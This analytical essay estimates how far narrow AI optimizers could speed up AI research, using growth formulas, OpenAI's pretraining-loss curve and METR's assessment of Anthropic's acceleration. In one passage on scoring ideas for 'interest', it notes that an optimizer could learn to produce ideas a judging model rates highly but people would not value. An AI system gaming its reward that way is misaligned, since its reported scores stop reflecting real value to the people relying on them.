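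Mathematical ideas take much less computing to check than new AI architectures. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 ideas. If each is a proof that a program can check in a minute, checking them all takes about a week on one machine. If each is a new architecture that needs 96 chip-hours, as the small Transformer did, testing them all takes 960,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.9 million. A large AI company can afford such a broad search, but it would only learn which ideas work in small models.

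The value of a training method can change with scale, whereas a correct proof stays correct and later work can build on every lemma in it. Failure in training is also harder to interpret. If a new architecture trains badly, the idea may be wrong, the learning rate may be wrong, or the code may contain a bug. The agents in the conference-paper study often concluded from a poor first test that the idea was bad.

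Mathematicians had also stated the famous conjectures precisely long before AI worked on them. Some AI research problems have an equally clear goal, such as reaching a lower loss with the same compute. Others begin when someone notices that the field is asking the wrong question. Progress on famous conjectures gives less evidence about AI's ability to notice this.

### Is invention more than search?

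One view is that invention is a separate ability that search does not provide. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on open-ended discovery. Raileanu said that agents make quick early gains on research problems and then level off, while human experts keep improving. Open questions have no ready-made score, so working out how to measure progress is part of the research. A search may also miss the steps that lead to a breakthrough because they don't look useful yet. A program looking for better calculating machines in the 1800s would have kept improving the abacus. Electronic computers later became possible because of the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals.

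The other view is that invention is a search over a much broader space, with better proposals. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that knowledge grows through variation and selection. It argues that reinforcement learning with checked answers is a real case of this process and that the resulting knowledge belongs to the AI system, not to the people who wrote its training text. If that is right, a system that makes good enough proposals could find the next Transformer with no goal more specific than reaching a lower loss.

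Raileanu's proposed remedies fit this second view well because they are changes to a search. They include keeping a varied population of ideas, rewarding novelty as well as performance, and having a language model judge which ideas a person would find interesting. But scoring interest requires judgement, and a system optimizing that score could learn to produce ideas that the model rates highly but a person would not find interesting.

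The second view seems more likely in principle, though the first fairly describes most systems tested up to mid-2026. DeepMind's learned rule and the recent proofs are hard to explain if search can never invent. But the research agents were bad at deciding which ideas deserved another try, and both the Transformer and reasoning training depended on people deciding this well. Better models may learn to do this, since nothing suggests that only people can. A useful sign would be a model that matches a human method like SDPO without having seen it, then does the same for other methods.

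Even if AI makes most decisions, people may still make the most important ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Such a count gives removing recurrence the same weight as each of Parmar's tuning choices.

### Estimating the reach for large new ideas

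For large changes of method, a sensible range for the share that narrow tools could reach is **0% to 20%**. The high figure comes from treating the Chinchilla rule as reachable and the other two advances, the Transformer and reasoning models, as out of reach. On a log scale, the rule supplied about 14% to 19% of the combined gain from the three, depending on whether one counts the Transformer's gain from later scaling and the reasoning models' gain from longer thinking. The low figure treats Chinchilla as out of reach too, because it began with people questioning an accepted result and committing a frontier-sized budget to test it.

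This range is less certain than the one for low-level efficiency. It rests on three historical cases, and an optimizer may contain a general model that is getting better at proposing methods. Such a system still counts as a narrow optimizer even if it can change anything to reduce the loss at several model sizes, because a person has fixed the problem and the score. If an optimizer passed tests like Epoch AI's on several methods it had not seen, that would justify a much higher figure.

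A low reach matters more over longer periods. Over a year or two, narrow optimizers can keep improving methods that people have already found. Over a decade, they would need new methods to improve. Kernel writers, for example, could speed up attention only after someone had invented it.

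## Combining the parts into one estimate and checking it

To turn the ranges for the separate sources into one figure, multiply each source's log share by its reach and add up the results. The sum, R, is the share of all progress that narrow optimizers could produce or speed up. If they make that part go s times as fast and everything else carries on as before, total progress speeds up by a factor of

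1 + R × (s − 1)

If software progress is 3× a year, effective compute doubles about four times a year. If R is one quarter, one of those four doublings comes from work the tools can speed up. Tripling the pace of that work turns one doubling into three, while the other three doublings don't change. Effective compute then doubles about six times a year instead of four, a 1.5× speedup.

### An illustrative example

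Take shares of 46% for spending, 14% for hardware and 40% for software. Assume, purely for illustration, that narrow optimizers reach 0% of spending, 25% of hardware and 50% of software. Then

R = 0.46 × 0 + 0.14 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.235

If reachable work goes three times as fast (s = 3), total progress speeds up by about 1.5×, and if it goes ten times as fast (s = 10), by about 3.1×. These speedups multiply the number of doublings a year, so effective compute would grow by about 57× a year with s = 3 and about 5,000× with s = 10, instead of 15.6×. No growth on record comes close to 5,000× a year, which is a reason to doubt either the formula or an s of 10.

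Software supplies 0.20 of the 0.235. An error of ten percentage points in software's reach changes R by 0.04, while the same error for hardware changes it by 0.014.

### Low and high values from the evidence

A single reach for all of software hides large differences between its parts, so the next step is to divide software's 1.58 yearly doublings among them. No one has measured the full split, and this one is partly guesswork. Refinements to the model recipe get 0.30, near the middle of the earlier estimates. Data gets 0.57, or 1.9 times as much, because *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that ratio, on a log scale, in experiments on yearly recipes and datasets. Scaling up older ideas gets 0.31, half its historical rate, because recent progress seems to have depended on it less. The remaining 0.40 is divided equally between post-training and large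 new methods, for lack of a better basis.

| Source | Doublings a year | Reach | Reachable doublings, low | Reachable doublings, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.81 | 0–5% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Price-performance | 0.58 | 5–30% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Low-level efficiency | 0.14 | 50–90% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Model recipe | 0.30 | 25–80% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Training data | 0.57 | 18–55% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Post-training | 0.20 | 15–60% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
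| Large new methods | 0.20 | 0–20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Scaling up older ideas | 0.31 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.11 | | 0.31 | 1.10 |

Dividing the last two totals by 4.11 gives an R of **0.075 to 0.27**. For software alone, the reach is 13% to 45%, so the 50% in the illustrative example was slightly too high.

| | R = 0.075 | R = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable work 3× as fast | 1.15× | 1.5× |
| Reachable work 10× as fast | 1.7× | 3.4× |

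If software progress is 10× a year and has the same mix, R rises only to between 0.09 and 0.32. But the mix may well differ, and R would fall if the extra progress came mostly from new methods.

The sources are unlikely to all be at their low ends, or all at their high ends. But their errors are probably somewhat correlated, because a better language model inside the optimizer would increase its reach for recipes, data and post-training at the same time.

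The value of s is even less certain than that of R. AlphaEvolve cut one tuning job from months to days, but s is an average over all the work within the tools' reach, including jobs where they save very little. It is also measured relative to how people worked during the period the trend covers. Developers have used automated tuning for years, so the measured trend already includes the gains from it.

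### When every gain must pass through a slow step

The formula lets reachable gains pile up without waiting for anything else. Often they do have to wait. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, covers the case where the steps come one after another. If p is the share of research time that a tool makes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p).

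A hypothetical team needs ten weeks to add one improvement to its training recipe. Tuning in small runs takes six weeks, and a larger confirmation run and its review take four. A tool that tunes ten times as fast cuts the six weeks to 0.6, so the whole process takes 4.6 weeks, a speedup of 2.2×. Instant tuning would still leave four weeks, which limits the speedup to 2.5×.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. Here are both, with 0.235 for R in one and for p in the other:

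| s | Gains add up separately | Every gain waits for the slow step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 10 | 3.1× | 1.3× |
| 100 | 24× | 1.3× |

R is a share of progress and p is a share of time, so we shouldn't expect them to be equal. The table only shows how much the results differ under the two assumptions.

Kernel changes are closer to the first assumption, because engineers can use a better tile size as soon as it passes the tests. Recipe and data changes are closer to the second, because developers have to test them in a larger run before trusting them.

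Even then, a slow step may delay the gains without capping them. If one confirmation run can test twenty changes together, a tool that finds twenty changes instead of two produces far more improvement in the same four weeks. The cap applies when each change needs its own run or its own reviewer. Real cases are probably somewhere in between, because testing many changes together makes it hard to see which ones helped.

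### Gains that run out

The formula also assumes that the reachable gains keep coming. Some can't, such as those from raising utilization, which has a ceiling.

In the illustrative example, narrow optimizers can reach 0.93 of the 3.97 yearly doublings. Suppose the stock of such gains is three years' worth, or 2.8 doublings, and nothing replenishes it. With s = 3, the tools use up the whole stock in the first year. That year brings 5.8 doublings, and each of the next two brings 3.0, for a total of 11.9. Three years at the normal rate without the tools would also have brought 11.9, so the tools would only have delivered the gains earlier.

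In reality the stock of things to tune refills, because new chips need new kernels and new architectures need new settings. The tools' long-run contribution depends on how fast people and other AI systems create things to tune. Once the tools can keep up, s matters little.

### Returns to research and the threshold of 1

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. The returns parameter, r, measures how much harder. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a common way to estimate it (Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*):

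r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles twice while research inputs double once, r is 2.

The value 1 becomes important if AI systems take over all of the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips do about twice as much research. But because research has become harder, keeping up the pace of doublings takes 2^(1/r) times as much of it as before. Whether the next doubling comes sooner or later depends on which number is larger. If the first doubling takes six months:

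| r | Research needed to keep the same pace | Research available | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4× | 2× | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 6, 12 and 24 months |

If this value is above 1, progress drives further progress and accelerates, whereas below 1 the feedback loop dies out. Forethought and others debate the first case, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

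Ho's survey for Epoch AI shows published estimates of r on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. Ho also reports Davidson and Daniel Eth's objection that these estimates assume software progress of only 3× a year. If progress were 10× a year, which is 2.1 times as fast on a log scale, an estimate of 0.7 would become about 1.5.

Scale-dependent innovations have the opposite effect. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3×. But some of the new methods work better only because the run was bigger, and the feedback loop is assumed to run on a fixed stock of chips. The company should therefore test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to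 match that result, the relevant gain is 2.5×.

Davidson considers such a correction small, because companies probably compare models trained only months apart. But on a log scale, 2.5× is about a quarter less than 3.3×, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. The estimates are so close to the threshold that even a small correction can move them across it.

A high r alone would not let narrow optimizers set off an explosion. More efficient software lets them test more candidates, but someone still has to supply the problems and the metrics. The process would sustain itself only if the gains from tuning were practically endless, or if general systems took over the rest of the research.

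### Experiments need compute

Labour is only one input to research. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 proxy runs a week, and its researchers use 600. An optimizer that can propose 10,000 candidates a week still gets only 1,000 runs, so the work goes at most 1.7 times as fast unless the optimizer picks better candidates or reduces the compute each test needs. Without those improvements, an s of 10 would require more chips as well as the software.

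*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two views of this bottleneck. On the strong view, extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. On the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. Recent evidence from Anthropic counts against the strong view, because progress there has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. This evidence does little to test the moderate view, because a doubling is still well below that limit.

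An earlier version of *Updates from METR report* estimated that fully automating AI research would make progress 2–3× faster, even without an explosion. The later version says only "much faster". If the original figure is about right, it casts doubt on the 3.4× in the high case with s = 10, because narrow optimizers can hardly speed up progress more than systems that do all the research. The most likely error is that s is too high, since compute shortages and slow confirmation runs would keep much of the reachable work from going ten times as fast.

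### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually good chance to check estimates like these. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the log-perplexity (prediction loss) of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

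METR fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and METR now puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

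Narrow optimizers are a poor explanation for a sevenfold speedup. They would have to make all the work they can reach about 23 times as fast if R is 0.27, and about 81 times as fast if R is 0.075. Converting loss to effective compute makes the gap even larger, because each further tenfold increase in compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The factor of seven has a weak baseline, because it compares a fast year with several years in which pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which base-model loss doesn't measure. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

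Averaging over both periods gives a smaller figure. From November 2022 to November 2026, METR's two lines fall by about 0.19 in total, or 0.047 a year. The recent rate is 3.3 times that average.

Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to one would hide some progress in the slow years. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

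### Why the capability scores show no break

If base models suddenly improved much faster, broad measures of capability should have sped up too. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in trend at that time.

Researchers at METR offered a possible explanation in December 2026. A model's benchmark score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long answer to work through a problem. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so scores reflect both abilities. For OpenAI's models, the balance between the two may have shifted while their combined effect rose steadily. Better use of long answers would have driven the gains while the loss was flat, and better prediction would have contributed more in 2026.

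A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the first half of this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, the sevenfold figure describes one component of progress that sped up as another slowed down, and doesn't measure the speed of AI progress as a whole.

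### Stored-up research

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without any help from AI tools. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used its spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2.

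The mechanism is sound, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it in another setting. If a company keeps finding better algorithms but can't use them in a large run, the improvements accumulate, and lifting the restriction lets it catch up very quickly, possibly to near its original trend. The 3.3× calculation above shows how this would look in the data. If the slow years only postponed the gains, the underlying rate is the average over the slow and recent periods, and the recent pace can't last.

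gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it. It doesn't rule out a role for AI either. A tool could have helped fix the pretraining problems or tune the accumulated changes so that they worked together. But a backlog means that the date of a fall in loss reveals little about when, or how, someone found the improvement behind it.

### Anthropic's loss and its overall pace

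Anthropic's records help separate the two accounts because Anthropic did not have the same stall. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values are not comparable.

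This is roughly what we would expect if catching up explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold figure. Both companies use AI heavily in their research, but OpenAI had the longer stall and the sharper break. However, Anthropic also seems to have sped up, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain that.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful here because it is broader and also captures gains from reinforcement learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses this index and draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent studying the company's internal data. On such an index, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so gaining twice as many points a year corresponds to about twice as many doublings of effective compute.

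Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

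If we take a doubling of pace and the 80% at face value, AI assistance alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, so R × (s − 1) would be 0.8. With an R of 0.27, reachable work would have to go about four times as fast, which is believable, but with an R of 0.075 it would have to go nearly 12 times as fast.

This calculation wrongly gives all the credit to narrow optimizers. Researchers at Anthropic also use general agents to write code, debug runs and analyse results, and much of that work has no fixed metric. The contribution of narrow search is therefore smaller than 0.8, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much. The estimate is compatible with the measured pace, but this is a weak test because a wide range of values for R and s would also be compatible.

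Critics have also questioned whether AI caused the acceleration. In a forum thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out after the assessment that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps both accelerations came from the same one-off benefit of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic obtained later. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

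In a reanalysis, *dprkay's Shortform*, another forum user, dprkay (2026), tries to separate a single jump from a lasting change in speed. After allowing for a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, dprkay still finds that the later slope is about 1.6 times the earlier one. dprkay lists other possible causes, including hiring and a rising share of compute for reinforcement learning. Two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and the reinforcement learning share may already be too high to double again.

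Evidence from unreleased models makes it less likely that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at the same speed as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern but argues that the internal ones do not. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of particular bottlenecks.

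### Pachocki's forecast

AI has recently produced many results in mathematics. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in the post that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five to six months at the 2026 rate, or about three to four years at the earlier rate.

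An avalanche of this kind would come mostly from new methods, where the estimated reach of narrow optimizers is only 0–20%. It could make AI progress much faster while lowering R, because new methods would make up more of the total. Each new method would also bring new settings to tune and new kernels to write, so there would be more work for the optimizers even as their share shrank.

The forecast is cautious and comes from someone who can see unpublished results, so it deserves some weight. But the loss curve adds little support for it, because a backlog of human research would produce the same steep fall.

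### Data that would separate tuning from new ideas

Waiting will help a little to show what caused the break. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If faster research was the cause, the fall should continue or get steeper, but a continued fall could also come from tuning, new ideas or bigger runs.

Knowing the training compute behind each of the 13 models would rule out one of these possibilities, because outsiders could then subtract the effect of bigger runs and see how much of the 2026 fall came from software. Running the new methods at last year's scale, as Davidson proposes, would also show how much of the software gain depends on growing compute.

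To tell tuning from invention, a developer would need to record, for each change in a large run, when it was first proposed and by whom or what, whether it came from a search space and metric fixed in advance, and how much it gained in small and large tests. The developer could then retrain a smaller model with only the changes found by search removed. The loss of efficiency would directly estimate how much the optimizers had contributed, though only at that scale. Including failed searches in the records would also show the total compute the optimizers used.

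Even this would not show how much faster the work had become, since people might have found the same improvements a month later. To estimate that speedup, s, a developer could randomly assign similar, well-specified problems to teams with or without the optimizer and compare how long they take to reach the same gain.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. Such limits would encourage companies to publish more data, but they could also make the data less reliable. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could worsen a model's loss without reducing its real ability, for example by changing the tokenizer or the training objective. To detect this, auditors would need access to the training code and data, which would also let them check the records of individual changes.
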